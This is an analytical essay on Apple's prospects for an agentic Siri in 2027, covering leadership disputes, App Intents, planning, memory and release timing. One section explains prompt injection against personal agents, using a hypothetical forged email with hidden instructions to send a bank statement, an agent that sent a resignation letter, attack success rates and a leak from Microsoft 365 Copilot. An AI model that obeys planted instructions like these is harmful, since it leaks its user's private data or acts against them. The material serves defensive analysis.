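Apple has often done well by entering a market after its competitors. The iPod was not the first digital music player, and the iPhone was not the first smartphone. In both cases Apple waited, whether by design or not, until it could fix what was wrong with the earlier products.

Holding a product back until it is ready might suit agents, because current ones are expensive or new, make mistakes, and require a great deal of trust, which Apple has spent years trying to earn on privacy. But Apple's recent record with Siri looks more like an inability to finish the product than a decision to hold it back. Apple started ahead of most competitors and then fell behind, and it advertised the better Siri long before it could deliver it.

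The other difference is that people who switch agents lose what the old one has learned about them, along with its saved routines and connections, whereas people who switched to an iPhone in 2007 gave up very little. In late 2026 the loss was still small, since even the earliest Muse users had only had it for three months, and a new agent with access to the same inbox could relearn a good deal in a day. After three years of routines and half-finished projects, switching would be more of a nuisance. If this is right, an agentic Siri in 2027 would still reach most people before they had settled on an alternative, and that wait would hurt Apple much less than a second delay of 27 months.

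## The case for caution

If waiting until 2027 would do Apple fairly little damage, the company needs only a moderately good reason to wait. The best reason is that an agent with access to someone's inbox and bank account can do harm that a chatbot can't, sometimes by following instructions in a stranger's email. Gurman attributes such worries to Craig Federighi, but Federighi's own public statements are much narrower.

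### Federighi's views

According to Rechsteiner, Gurman describes Federighi as an AI sceptic with concerns about privacy, security, the consequences for society and the effects on jobs. Gurman presumably relied on unnamed people, some of whom may have disagreed with Federighi. Alongside this description, Rechsteiner quotes Federighi only on privacy. "Sceptic" is also vague, since someone could have all four concerns and still approve an agent with tight limits.

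Only privacy and security directly affect how Apple would design an agent. The concern about jobs is a weak reason for Apple to go slowly, because three competitors already sell agents and delaying Siri would not protect anyone's job from them. The social concern is harder to assess without knowing what Federighi has in mind. If he worries that people will rely too heavily on AI, Ternus shares that concern. MacDailyNews' *Apple CEO John Ternus on the iPhone Duo* (2026) covers a September interview with the French host Mouloud Achour, and its headline quotes Ternus as saying that Siri AI "is not your friend".

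At WWDC in June 2026, Federighi described privacy in AI as "non-negotiable". At WWDC 2025, he had told developers that the more personal Siri needed more time to reach Apple's quality bar. These remarks are only weak evidence that he is cautious. Neither is about agents, and almost any Apple executive could have made either one, because the company has sold its products on privacy and quality for years.

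If Apple means "non-negotiable" literally, that limits how it can design an agentic Siri. The competing agents all run in data centres, and Apple could do the same only if it could show that its own staff had no way to read what was stored there. This constraint would apply whoever ran Apple's software.

### Ternus on the earnings call

Ternus made a similar promise to investors on 2 November. According to the AI-assisted Chinese translation of his opening remarks in 中金在线's *苹果财报会实录* (2026), he said that Siri AI has the necessary privacy protections built in and that nobody, including Apple, can access users' data. He then described the iPhone as a personal hub that understands its owner's life through messages, photos, notes and apps.

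When analysts asked about the industry's shift towards agentic products such as Muse, Ternus said that Siri's architecture left room to expand. He also stressed security and privacy, and Herrera reports that he cautioned that users must be fully aware of what access they are granting.

AppleInsider reports that Apple will hold agentic tools back until it is sure that users truly understand the risks, which is a stronger claim than Herrera's. Apple could meet the requirement in Herrera's account with a clear permission screen. Under AppleInsider's version, it would also have to find out whether people had understood that screen, which could take a long time and might never fully succeed. 中金在线's own summary of the call is closer to AppleInsider's version, saying that Apple will not rush to grant uncontrolled permissions to autonomous agents. But that is an editor's wording, and "uncontrolled"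 still allows for agents with controls. Herrera quotes several of Ternus's phrases directly, so the safer reading is that Ternus gave a warning without setting a test that Siri has to pass.

Herrera thought Ternus stuck mostly to scripted marketing points, as did the Bloomberg Opinion columnist Dave Lee, whose criticism appears in MacDailyNews' *Apple CEO John Ternus criticized for delivering scripted first earnings call* (2026). Scripted answers are a better guide to what Apple's leadership has agreed to say than to what Ternus thinks. Still, the agreed position seems to have moved a little. When an analyst asked Tim Cook about agents on the spring call, he declined to discuss the product roadmap and returned to iPhone demand, according to PYMNTS's *Apple’s AI Challenge Moves to Center Stage as Ternus Era Begins*. Ternus also gave few details, but he accepted that Siri could become more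 agentic and said what worried him about it.

None of this contradicts the reported pressure on Federighi, but the headline of an article from the day before the call is hard to reconcile with a chief executive who is frustrated by his company's lack of urgency. *Apple's New CEO Isn't Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI* (Blake, 2026) discusses a profile of Ternus in Wired. Headlines simplify, though, and chief executives often sound calmer in magazines than in meetings, so the difference is probably more one of mood than of policy.

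Ternus demands that the agent ship quickly and that users know what they are agreeing to. These demands would conflict if the agent were due before its permissions were ready, and Federighi would have to tell him so.

The condition also has a gap. A person who knows exactly what an agent can access can still be robbed through it, because the attacker never asked for permission.

### Private data, untrusted text and the power to act

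An agent may act on a wrong answer before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot's user can see the answer and ignore it.

In June 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, used the term "lethal trifecta" for the most dangerous arrangement, an AI system that can read private data, is exposed to content from strangers, and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents data theft, because an attacker needs something worth stealing, a way to reach the system, and a way to get the data out. The agent chasing an airline refund needs all three, since it reads its owner's inbox and bank account, anyone can email that inbox, and it has to send replies.

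The usual attack on such a system is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the AI in an email, web page or file. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the email it is reading as one stream of text. Developers train models to obey the user and treat all other text as information, but a well-written message can sometimes override this learned behavior.

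Suppose that on day 5 of the refund, the email asking for a receipt is a forgery. It looks ordinary to a human reader, but it contains an instruction, invisible on the screen, for any AI handling the claim to attach the latest bank statement. A request for documents from the airline is expected at this stage, so this one doesn't look strange. The forger doesn't need to know about this refund, because if the same email goes to a million people, some will be waiting for money from that airline.

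In December 2025 OpenAI described a comparable attack, found by an automated attacker it had built to test the agent in Atlas, its web browser. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation. OpenAI said it had strengthened the agent against this attack, but that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

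A phone is an especially valuable target for attackers because it holds photographs of passports, years of conversations and, often, the one-time codes that banks send by text message. Siri AI's ability to search text conversations is one of Apple's few advantages over Dots, but it would also let an attacker who hijacked Siri steal more. Standing tasks increase the risk because the agent reads many more messages over two weeks than in one conversation, and nobody is watching it for most of that time.

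### How often the attacks work

In February 2026, Anthropic published some of the more useful figures in the system card (a document on a model's abilities and safety tests) for its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic tested the model with an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that adapts its attempts to the model. In one set of tests, the model came across hidden instructions while operating a computer through the screen, as Grok Bot does when an app offers no direct connection.

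| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Operating a computer, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer, up to 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer, up to 200 attempts, with added safeguards | 57.1% |
| Writing code, up to 200 attempts | 0% |

In the figures for 200 attempts, an attack counts as successful if any one attempt worked. These figures are relevant to a product that anyone can subscribe to, even though nobody could send one person 200 strange emails without being noticed. An attacker can buy the same agent, practise on a private account until something works, and then send only the successful version.

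The zero for coding is encouraging because it means vulnerability depends heavily on the setting. But that result doesn't transfer easily to a phone, where the agent would read whatever strangers chose to send. Anthropic has also released stronger models since February, which may resist these attacks much better. The tests were deliberately hostile, so they measure what a determined attacker could do, not how often an ordinary user would be harmed.

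Even a low attack success rate matters when millions of people use agents. According to Prior, Gene Munster estimates that about 20 million people already rely on personal agents and that the number could reach a billion within a few years. If a malicious email reached all 20 million and worked on only one agent in a thousand, it would hijack 20,000 of them. Apple has 2.5 billion active devices, so it would have to consider rates far below any in the table.

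### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest protection is for the agent to ask the user before making any payment or sending any message. In the refund example, it would ask three times in two weeks, which is a small burden. On day 5, the user would see a reply to the supposed airline with a bank statement attached, and a careful person would stop it.

People become less careful the more often they are asked for approval. Someone with 20 standing tasks might get several requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, and would soon approve them by reflex. Asking only about serious actions helps, but then the software has to judge which actions are serious. An agent that asks only before sending email would also miss some leaks, because opening a web page can pass information to whoever runs the site if the address contains that information.

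Narrow permissions rely less on the user's attention. Apple could let the agent read only the airline's emails and check with the bank only whether the refund had arrived. A hidden instruction to send the bank statement would fail because the agent would have no access to it. The agent's permissions could also expire once the refund was paid.

Restricting access this way makes an agent less useful than it might first appear. Airlines often hand refunds to a payment company that writes from a different address, and an agent that can read only the airline's mail would never see a question from that company. The claim would stall, just as it does when a busy person misses an email. The user could widen the agent's access, but only if they knew it was necessary. Broad access is risky largely because agents need it to handle unexpected problems well.

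Apple's specialities, on-device processing and Private Cloud Compute, mainly protect users' data from a curious employee or a break-in at the data centre. When the work stays on the phone, no company's server holds the data. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to extend that protection to larger models, and said in 2024 that outside researchers could inspect the software. These measures do little about prompt injection, because a hijacked agent sends the data out itself, using the access its owner gave it. Ternus's assurance that nobody can access users' data is about employees and break-ins, and would not cover prompt injection.

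Both protections also make standing tasks harder to build. The phone's models are smaller, and the phone runs on a battery and is sometimes off. A Private Cloud Compute server deletes each request after answering it, which suits a question about a hotel booking but not a job that lasts two weeks. The phone would have to keep the history of the refund and send the relevant part each time, or Apple would have to add storage that only the user's devices could unlock. Neither sounds impossible, but Meta and OpenAI avoid the problem by giving each agent a computer that stays on.

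The cloud also costs money. *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026) quotes Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, saying that Apple will count Siri AI's cloud costs under its services business. Parekh added that these costs, and the revenue Apple defers to cover bundled services, will affect its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs. Apple expects a margin of 45% to 46% for the December quarter, down from 47.9%. Memory prices are the main cause, but Herrera reports that Apple also blamed the cost of ramping up Siri AI.

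Those are the costs of an assistant that mostly waits for a question. An agent that checked an inbox every hour for two weeks would make 336 checks for one refund, and most would find nothing. Apple could sharply reduce that number by having the phone run the larger model only when relevant mail arrives. Apple would probably also reserve the best version of a private agent for people who pay for iCloud+, following the pattern of Siri AI's usage limits.

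### Competitors' safeguards in use

Supporters of moving faster can point out that Apple's competitors faced the same problems and released their products anyway. Wheatley (2026), in *Apple's stock drops as new CEO John Ternus delivers his first earnings*, considers Siri AI outdated at launch because Dots and Muse could already carry out multistep tasks. Both also have safeguards, such as Muse's approval requests and the limits on what a Dot may do unprompted. Apple could adopt similar measures without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

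This is a good reply to anyone who thinks safe agents must wait until researchers have solved prompt injection, but it is much weaker evidence that the existing safeguards are good enough. Wheatley compares what the products can do, not how often they go wrong. Meta and OpenAI have explained how their protections work, but those explanations don't show how often the protections fail. By early December, neither product had been available for more than three months.

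A few months without a well-known disaster would prove little about how safe these agents are. Criminals put more effort into attacking products with more users, and someone whose agent forwarded a bank statement might never find out. Early customers for Dots and Grok Bot paid a lot and often used them at work, so they probably watched their agents more closely than a typical iPhone owner would watch a feature that arrived in a free update.

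The record of an older assistant is more informative. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. A single email could make Copilot leak internal information without the recipient clicking on anything. The researchers had got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. Supporters of caution can cite the failure of a large company's safeguards, while supporters of a faster release can cite the repair, which came before any known harm.

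Another weakness of caution is that Apple's customers don't have to wait for Siri. Someone who wants an agent can install Muse on an iPhone today and connect it to the inbox Siri would use. Holding Siri back spares Apple the blame if that goes wrong, but it protects only customers who would otherwise have used Siri and no other agent. They probably include the many people who never install an AI app, who may also be the least prepared to supervise an agent.

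Those people could get much of the benefit without most of the risk. In the refund example, the agent was useful mainly because it noticed the airline's question on day 5. A Siri that watched for the reply, found the receipt and told its owner, but could not send anything or open web pages by itself, would still have saved the claim. A forged email could still make it give bad advice, such as to pay a fee at a false address, and people might trust that advice more because it came from Siri, but Siri could not hand over the bank statement. Apple already does something similar on a very small scale with Safari's Notify Me, so it could offer standing tasks like this well before it was ready to let Siri act alone.

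## Whether Siri can become an agent by 2027

To be an agent, Siri must be able to do five things: act in apps, remember what matters, plan jobs with many steps, recover when a step fails, and run in the background. Apple is furthest along with actions in apps and has the most left to do on background running. Siri AI stops once it has dealt with a request, but even a Siri that only watched an inbox and reported back would have to keep working for days after a conversation ended.

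| What an agent needs | Released in iOS 27 | In testing with iOS 27.3 | Only reported, or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in apps | Actions in the types of app that Apple chose | Actions across 15 Apple apps, and a preview for all other developers | Computer use |
| Memory | Search of messages, emails and photos; past chats in the Siri app | Answers drawn from the user's health data | A "memory graph", found in the test software |
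| Planning | Short sequences, such as editing photos and sharing them | Written instructions for jobs of up to 32 actions | Plans that run for days |
| Background running | Safari's Notify Me | Nothing new announced | Standing tasks |
| Recovery from errors | Questions to the user when a detail is missing | Follow-up questions from an app in the middle of a job | Noticing and undoing a wrong action |

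### How App Intents work

Siri acts in an app through App Intents, the interface in which developers declare what Siri may do there. If an airline wanted Siri to handle refunds, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The airline's programmers write an action called "Request a refund". They describe it in plain words, list the details it needs (a booking and a reason) and attach the code that files the claim.
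2. When someone installs the airline's app, the phone adds this description to its list of available actions.
3. The user says "get my money back for the Lisbon flight". Siri AI's model compares the request with the descriptions on the list and picks the airline's action.
4. Siri fills in the details. It might take the booking from a confirmation email and the reason from the cancellation notice. If it can't find one of them, it asks.
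5. The phone runs the airline's code, which files the claim and returns a claim number.

The model picks an action and supplies the details, and the airline's own code carries it out, so the model never has to press the app's buttons. This makes the method fast and fairly predictable.

When iOS 27 came out, few apps could take natural requests through Siri AI. Voorhees (2026) explains in *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs* that these requests worked only where Apple had written a schema, a template for a common kind of action such as adding a reminder or sending a message. Other apps had to rely on fixed phrases that included the app's name. Developers objected early. At Apple's WWDC lab in June, one asked why Apple had chosen fixed schemas over the more flexible written instructions that other AI products use.

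On 3 November Apple largely gave them what they wanted. A developer preview, released with the iOS 27.3 test software, lets any app offer any action to Siri AI. Voorhees reports that developers mark their actions as tools, up to 40 per app, and that Siri can then choose among them without the user having to say a set phrase. Often the user doesn't need to name the app either. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*, quotes an example from 9to5Mac in which a ride is in progress on the screen and "change the ride address" goes to the app running the ride.

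Developers can test these apps internally now, but the public will have to wait because Apple will not accept App Store submissions until spring 2027, according to *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026).

How much Siri can do after that depends on which developers take part. The ones Tsai quotes are delighted, and one of them, Greg Pierce, had not expected anything like this before the next WWDC. But they write iPhone apps for a living and follow Apple closely. Many of the jobs people would most like to hand over are awkward because the company involved prefers them that way. An airline has an obvious reason to declare "book a flight" but very little reason to declare "request a refund", and a gym has very little reason to declare "cancel my membership".

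Siri AI's availability is also limited in Europe. Rui Carmo, another of the writers Tsai quotes, found the announcement "vaguely insulting" because he could not use Siri AI on an iPhone in the EU. Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) also reports EU restrictions on the preview, along with daily limits and future charges for heavier use. A European bank or railway has little reason to build for an assistant that most of its customers can't use.

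### Apps that declare nothing

Computer use works without help from the app's developer. The software takes a screenshot, and a model decides where to click or what to type. The software performs that action and takes another screenshot to check what changed. An agent could fill in the airline's web form this way even if the airline had never added support for Siri. Grok Bot already works this way when it has to, but Apple has no such tool.

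The method is slow because almost every click requires a new screenshot and another decision from the model. A form with a dozen fields might take 20 rounds or more, while one App Intent could file the same claim in one step. Page redesigns can also cause errors.

Letting a model operate apps through the screen is also harder to secure than App Intents, because the model can read whatever is displayed, including text from strangers, and press any button the user could. With App Intents, a bank can let Siri check a balance without declaring an action for transfers. A hidden instruction in an email could still mislead Siri, but Siri would have fewer ways to do damage.

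Apple already has some of the parts needed for computer use. Siri AI can read the screen, and Voice Control, an accessibility feature from 2019, lets people press buttons by saying their names. Apple still needs a model that chooses the right button almost every time. Safari would be a sensible place to start, since Apple controls the browser, and many airlines, landlords and town councils do their business through web forms. Without computer use, an agentic Siri could still be good at jobs inside apps that connect well with it, but it could pursue a refund only if the airline let Siri do so.

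### What iOS 27.3 adds

The new version of iOS lets Siri AI take actions in 15 of Apple's own apps. *Siri AI’s Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (Viticci, 2026) quotes Apple's list, which includes Mail, Messages, Maps, Photos, Shortcuts, Weather and the Mac's Finder. In Apple's examples, a user asks for a coffee shop they visited last week, or has Siri archive every file that nobody has opened in over a year. *iOS 27.3 und Co* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) adds that Siri AI can answer questions about the user's health data and take account of web pages in Safari.

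The archiving example comes closest to what an agent does. One request could move dozens of files without the user naming them. But Siri starts when someone asks and stops once the files are archived, so if more files go stale next month, the user has to ask again. すまほん!! made the same point about the Siri AI available in early November, which could not take a goal and keep working on it in the background.

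Apple had not released iOS 27.3 by 4 December. Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) reports that Apple released the third test version to developers on 30 November and to public testers a day later, and that it fixes a privacy bug in Siri AI. AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) predicts the final version will arrive later in December, and Schwarzenbach expects it mid-month. Voorhees had guessed January, based on Apple's past habits, so the update may arrive slightly earlier than that.

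### Planning and recovering from errors

For longer jobs, the preview introduces skills, which are text files of instructions that developers include in their apps. Viticci found that the part of Siri AI that handles them is called "agentic planner" in Apple's code. The planner receives a list of skills with short descriptions, picks one that fits the request and only then loads the full instructions. Apple tells developers to specify which action Siri should use at each step, the order of the steps and what Siri should avoid. A skill can chain up to 32 actions, according to Voorhees.

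One of Apple's examples is a request to send "my favorite sneakers" to a partner in a messaging app. Siri has to find the shoes the user saved in a shopping app, work out who the partner is, look that person up in Contacts and send the message. This requires planning across two companies' apps, though it would probably take less than a minute.

A skill is a plan written in advance, so it should work well for jobs the developer foresaw. It helps much less when the airline replies by offering a voucher and suggesting a call to a call centre. The model then has to make its own plan, and Apple's published examples don't show it doing that.

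Small error rates also compound over long chains of actions. If each action works 99% of the time and Siri can't repair a failure, a chain of 32 actions will finish correctly about 72% of the time. At 95% per action, the figure falls to about 19%. This assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are, but a Siri that handles three-step requests well could still be poor at long ones.

Apple has done some work on recovering from errors. Viticci lists a function in the planner that receives a skill's result or a follow-up question, so an app can ask which of two bookings the user meant instead of failing. Mistakes are much harder to catch when the app reports success, for instance after filing a claim for the wrong flight. Siri would have to compare the result with what the user wanted and then withdraw the claim, if the airline had declared an action for that. Viticci's experience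 with the first version isn't reassuring. Six Colors' *Siri AI keeps on improving* (2026) quotes him as writing that inside apps it was "a bit unclear what would work and what would break".

### The memory graph and background running

In early November, someone known as pdfu found signs of a long-term memory for Siri AI in the iOS 27.3 test software. Quintet (2026), in *Apple May Be Teaching Siri AI to Remember People and Routines*, describes it as a "memory graph" based on Kùzu, a database that stores things together with the links between them. The minor Hungarian site iTouch.hu gives the most detail, in *Siri AI memóriarendszert kap iOS 27.3-ban* (2026). The system stores "memory atoms", small records of a fact, an opinion or an event, and labels each with a time, place, person or topic. It collects them from sources such as the user's own contact card and past conversations with Siri.

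With a memory like this, Siri could link "my sister" to a name, an address and a nut allergy without searching old messages each time. Muse already has something similar.

iTouch.hu's headline presents the memory as part of iOS 27.3, which is too strong. Apple has not announced it, and Levytam (2026), in *Apple Developing Siri AI 'Memory Graph' for Personal Context*, reports that important parts are unfinished. Companies often leave early code in test software for features that arrive a year later or never. The discovery is decent evidence that Apple is working on memory and weak evidence about when people will get it.

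A standing task also needs a second kind of memory. To chase a refund, Siri would have to keep a record of the job, including when it filed the claim, what the airline has asked for since and when to check again. The records iTouch.hu describes are mostly about the owner's life, though the same database could presumably hold this record too.

Apple's design makes it harder for Siri to run jobs in the background. An App Intent runs the app's code on the user's device, so Siri can't use one while the phone is off. Developers can also require the owner to unlock the phone before an action runs, which is sensible for a payment but would hold up an overnight job. Voorhees reports that requests using the new tools also go through Private Cloud Compute, which keeps no history of a job, so each step would depend on both the phone and the server.

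A simpler background service is still possible. Shortcuts, Apple's app for automating routines, can already run a fixed list of actions at a set time. If Siri ran once an hour, checked for relevant mail and read its notes on the refund, that would be enough for many standing tasks. A delay of a few hours hardly matters when the airline takes days to reply. A device that stays plugged in could run these checks instead. The HomePod mini 2, a speaker, gets Siri AI with iOS 27.3, but Schwarzenbach notes that it needs a compatible iPhone or iPad to work.

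### The dates for a 2027 agent

Apple announced iOS 27 on 8 June 2026 and released it 14 weeks later, on 14 September. It had given no dates for iOS 28 by early December, but it has followed much the same calendar for years. If it keeps to it in 2027, an agent released that year has to fit the following schedule.

| When | What is due | What the agent needs by then |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | iOS 27.3, by outside estimates | Actions in Apple's own apps that work for ordinary users |
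| Spring 2027 | Siri tools and skills from other developers in the App Store | Enough well-known apps to be useful |
| June 2027 | WWDC and the first iOS 28 test version | A working version and a decision on what it may do without asking |
| June to September 2027 | Public testing | Repairs, including to security flaws that outsiders find |
| September 2027 | iOS 28 | Release, perhaps as a beta and in English only |
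| October to December 2027 | Updates to iOS 28 | Release of anything that missed September |

The schedule is tightest in the spring, when Apple will see how Siri handles thousands of other companies' apps only one to three months before it has to decide what to promise at WWDC. It could announce an agent based on internal tests, but that would be uncomfortably close to what it did in 2024. Or it could launch with its own 15 apps and add others as they prove reliable.

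An Apple agent that missed September could still arrive in 2027, since Apple used updates in the autumn of 2026 to bring Siri AI to more languages and then to more apps (last row). In either case, it would come about a year after Dots and Muse. Chawake (2026), in *Apple's AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead*, blames Apple's slow release cycle for the risk of being late.

### How likely 2027 is

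Whether Siri can become an agent by 2027 depends largely on what counts as an agent. The Siri Gurman describes would keep working on tasks between conversations, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Could Turn Siri AI Into an Autonomous Agent in 2027 [Gurman]*. By that definition, a Siri that carried out 32 actions in one go and then stopped would not be an agent, though Apple might well market it as one.

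The 2027 date is still only Gurman's belief, although his post advertising the newsletter, which すまほん!! reproduces, makes it sound like Apple's. The post says "Apple eyes autonomous, agentic Siri as early as next year", which is a stronger claim than the newsletter makes. The newsletter is a better guide than a one-line summary, and "as early as" would also allow a 2028 release.

Viticci reached a similar view without relying on Gurman's sources. Four days before the newsletter, after studying the test software, he wrote that he was "very confident" that Apple was building a Siri agent for iOS 28. He reasoned that Apple could not have opened Siri AI to every app two months after launch unless the underlying design was flexible. He was inferring a plan from code, however, and may have underestimated how much of an agent lies outside that code.

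Apple's record with Siri is the main reason for doubt. The 2024 demonstration, in which Siri worked out a mother's flight and lunch plans from messages and emails, took 27 months to become a product. In May 2026, MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* reported Gurman's expectation that even the finished version might carry a "beta" label, and it did. But Apple has mostly kept to its dates since then. It released Siri AI the September after announcing it, except in the EU and China, and the developer preview came sooner than developers expected. Jason Snell of Six Colors, who thinks Apple lost two years to its earlier mistakes, takes the preview as a sign of urgency. The earlier delay still matters, but the two recent releases deserve more weight because they come from the rebuilt Siri and the present team.

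Better models also help. According to Apple's text in MacTech's *apple accelerates app development with new intelligence frameworks and advanced tools* (2026), the company built its current models with Google and its Gemini models, so it doesn't have to match the leading laboratories alone. Replacing the model should be fairly easy, because Siri's tools and skills are largely written descriptions that any capable model can read. Apple's file-management skills, for example, explain its tools by comparing them with bash commands, which language models learn in training. A stronger model would plan better and recover from more of its mistakes, but it wouldn't make an airline declare a refund action or give Siri a place to keep working while the phone is locked. Dots, Muse and Grok Bot suggest that models were already good enough for a first agent in 2026, so Apple's remaining delay probably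 has more to do with the software around the model.

There is perhaps an 80% chance that Apple will announce a Siri with at least some standing tasks at WWDC 2027. If it does, the chance that some iPhone owners can use them by the end of the year is perhaps 75%, given how recently Apple was hurt by announcing Siri features too early. The overall chance of a limited agent in 2027 is therefore about 60%, and it would most likely be one that watches, prepares and asks before it acts. The chance of a Siri that can work unattended on almost any website, as Muse could in the autumn of 2026, is much lower, at around 15%. If Apple's spring date for other developers' apps slips, the chance of a limited agent should fall from 60% to about 45%, because Apple would reach WWDC with almost no experience of Siri working in those apps.

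## Whether management is what slows Apple, and what Ternus is changing

Apple's chances of releasing an agent in 2027 depend partly on how quickly its managers agree on what to build. Gurman blames Apple's pace partly on how Craig Federighi runs the software organisation, a separate complaint from Federighi's reported scepticism about AI. A manager who plans only a year ahead might never start the parts of an agent that take longest to build, whereas scepticism might just delay the agent's approval.

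### The complaints about Federighi

According to Rechsteiner, Gurman reports that Federighi plans 12 to 18 months ahead, while Apple's hardware groups plan several years ahead. Federighi often argues until people who disagree with him give up. TecStudio says he also gets involved in the smallest details and uses his technical knowledge to shut down other people's ideas. Employees told Gurman that the software and design teams feel they have "limited influence" over the direction of products.

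A short planning horizon matters most where software depends on hardware. If Federighi's teams decided in early 2027 that Siri needed a larger model on the phone, Apple would already have designed that year's iPhones and probably much of the next year's. Servers that keep a standing task running for weeks also take time to build. Given his hardware background, Ternus would notice this kind of problem quickly.

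For features, though, 12 to 18 months is a reasonable horizon. None of the three competing agents was on sale in November 2025, and a detailed software plan from 2023 would have missed most later developments in AI. Apple probably needs long plans for chips and data centres and short ones for the software that runs on them. The retellings don't make clear whether Federighi's horizon covers both. TecStudio says Ternus wants to end the mismatch between software and hardware, but the other close retellings don't attribute that wish to him.

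The effect of the arguing is harder to judge. A manager who wins every argument can decide quickly, but people later stop bringing him ideas. Suppose an engineer proposes that Siri keep a record of each refund claim on Apple's servers, and Federighi argues against it on privacy grounds until the engineer drops it. He may have delayed a useful agent by a year or stopped Apple from building something it would have regretted, and colleagues who lost the argument would probably describe both cases the same way.

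### Siri AI and the 2025 meeting

Federighi's best defence is that Siri AI came out. Siri moved into his organisation in March 2025, and the rebuilt version reached the public 18 months later, which is the upper end of his planning horizon. He took over the rest of Apple's AI only nine months before the release. Quintet reports the complaints but also notes that Federighi helped deliver the new Siri after years of delays. Eighteen months is fairly quick for rebuilding an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people.

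Federighi deserves only part of the credit for the new Siri, because Mike Rockwell led the rebuild and Google's models helped. Federighi was also already software chief in June 2024, when Apple demonstrated a Siri that it could not finish.

*秘密会议、高管出局、押注谷歌Gemini*, an article by 董 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relays an earlier Bloomberg account of a secret meeting of Apple's top executives in early 2025. Jeff Williams, then chief operating officer, ran the meeting, and Tim Cook did not attend. The executives concluded that Apple's failure in AI came from its culture, structure and leadership as well as its technology. Too many people shared decisions, responsibilities were unclear, and AI had never been a high enough priority.

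Rockwell offered to take over. According to 董, he wanted to run all of Apple's AI and report directly to Cook, but Federighi insisted that Rockwell take only Siri and report to him instead. Rockwell also hoped to become a senior vice president, but he did not. He thought Federighi lacked urgency and had been slow to grasp how much AI mattered.

Cook then involved himself in AI more than in any other product of the previous decade. He made some decisions alone and pressed Federighi and other executives to take it more seriously. Ternus was therefore at least the second chief executive to push Federighi on AI when the two met in the autumn of 2026.

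This history makes the complaint about urgency more credible, because the complaint is much older than Ternus's time in charge and did not come only from disappointed junior staff. It also makes Siri AI weaker evidence in Federighi's favor, since he may have needed Cook's pressure to deliver it. But both accounts come from Bloomberg, so they may share sources and a point of view.

The 2025 meeting also helps explain why Federighi has so much control. Apple had decided that too many people were making its AI decisions, so it put nearly all of those decisions under him. Teams that used to have a say would feel they had lost influence even if the new arrangement worked well.

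Some critics may also want something for themselves. Rockwell's case shows how a complaint about a colleague's urgency can accompany a bid for part of that colleague's job. There is no sign that Rockwell was one of Gurman's sources, but Apple must have other executives who would gain from a smaller role for Federighi. Designers who lost arguments with him have a simpler grievance. These critics can still be right, and they know far more about how he works than anyone outside the company.

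The releases from Federighi's teams are better evidence about his management than anyone's opinion of him. Shortly before the newsletter, they opened Siri AI to every app and gave it a planner for longer jobs. A software chief determined to block an agent is unlikely to have let them build that. His style may well have slowed Apple before 2025, and it may still be slowing it somewhat. But a manager who argued less would still have to solve background running and win over reluctant companies such as airlines.

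### Rockwell's possible departure

Apple could also lose Rockwell, who did most to get Siri AI finished. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Boss May Leave* (2026) quotes Gurman's report that Rockwell "continues to seriously consider stepping down" and could leave Apple altogether in 2027. Gurman thinks losing him would be a major blow.

According to Rechsteiner, Gurman had already reported in April that Rockwell was thinking of leaving but was unlikely to go before the Siri overhaul was complete. Siri AI has been available since September, although still in beta, so that reason to stay is now much weaker.

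Rockwell also gave Apple's public explanation for the Siri AI delay (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). Building an agent would need someone with similar authority, because it depends on several groups with different priorities. The model team wants more data, the privacy team wants less of it to leave the phone, and the people responsible for battery life would prefer no overnight processing.

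The accounts differ slightly on who would replace Rockwell. MacRumors says responsibility for Siri would likely fall to one of two people. Rechsteiner expects Apple to divide the work between Amar Subramanya, who runs its AI models, and Sebastien Marineau, a deputy of Federighi's whom some at Apple reportedly see as his possible successor. 凤凰网's *古尔曼：苹果Siri负责人罗克韦尔考虑2027年卸任* (2026) also says the two men would share some of Rockwell's duties.

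Subramanya would be a strong candidate on technical grounds. 凤凰网 reports that he managed engineering for Google's Gemini assistant and later worked at Microsoft, and Siri's models now depend partly on Gemini. Splitting the job would be riskier, because it could bring back the unclear responsibilities that Apple's executives blamed in 2025. Both men already report to Federighi, so Federighi would make the final decision on Siri more often. He would also lose a deputy who was apparently willing to disagree with him.

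The damage would depend on when Rockwell left and what his successor did. By the second half of 2027, Apple would have made most of its decisions about iOS 28, but if he left in January, someone new would have to defend features they had not chosen. The worst outcome would be a successor who wanted to rebuild Siri again. Rockwell did that in 2025 with good results, but customers waited a long time for them.

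Gurman's reports of possible departures call for some caution. In December 2025 he reported that Johny Srouji, then Apple's chip chief, might leave. Rechsteiner writes that Srouji promptly contradicted this in an internal memo, and Srouji has since become chief hardware officer. Gurman may still have been right, because people sometimes consider leaving and then accept a better job. The same could happen with Rockwell, who had once hoped for a promotion. The chance that he will still be running Siri at the end of 2027 is probably about 50%.

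Apple had announced no change in his position by early December. On 22 November, Levytam (2026) reported in *Apple Reportedly Cuts Siri Jobs Tied to Older Infrastructure* that recent layoffs had affected people who worked on Siri's older systems, not the newer AI behind the rebuilt assistant. Two days earlier, Apple had listed jobs for building a personal agent, so it seems to be moving resources from the old Siri to the next one. The layoffs carry some risk, because many iPhones can't run Siri AI and presumably still need the old systems.

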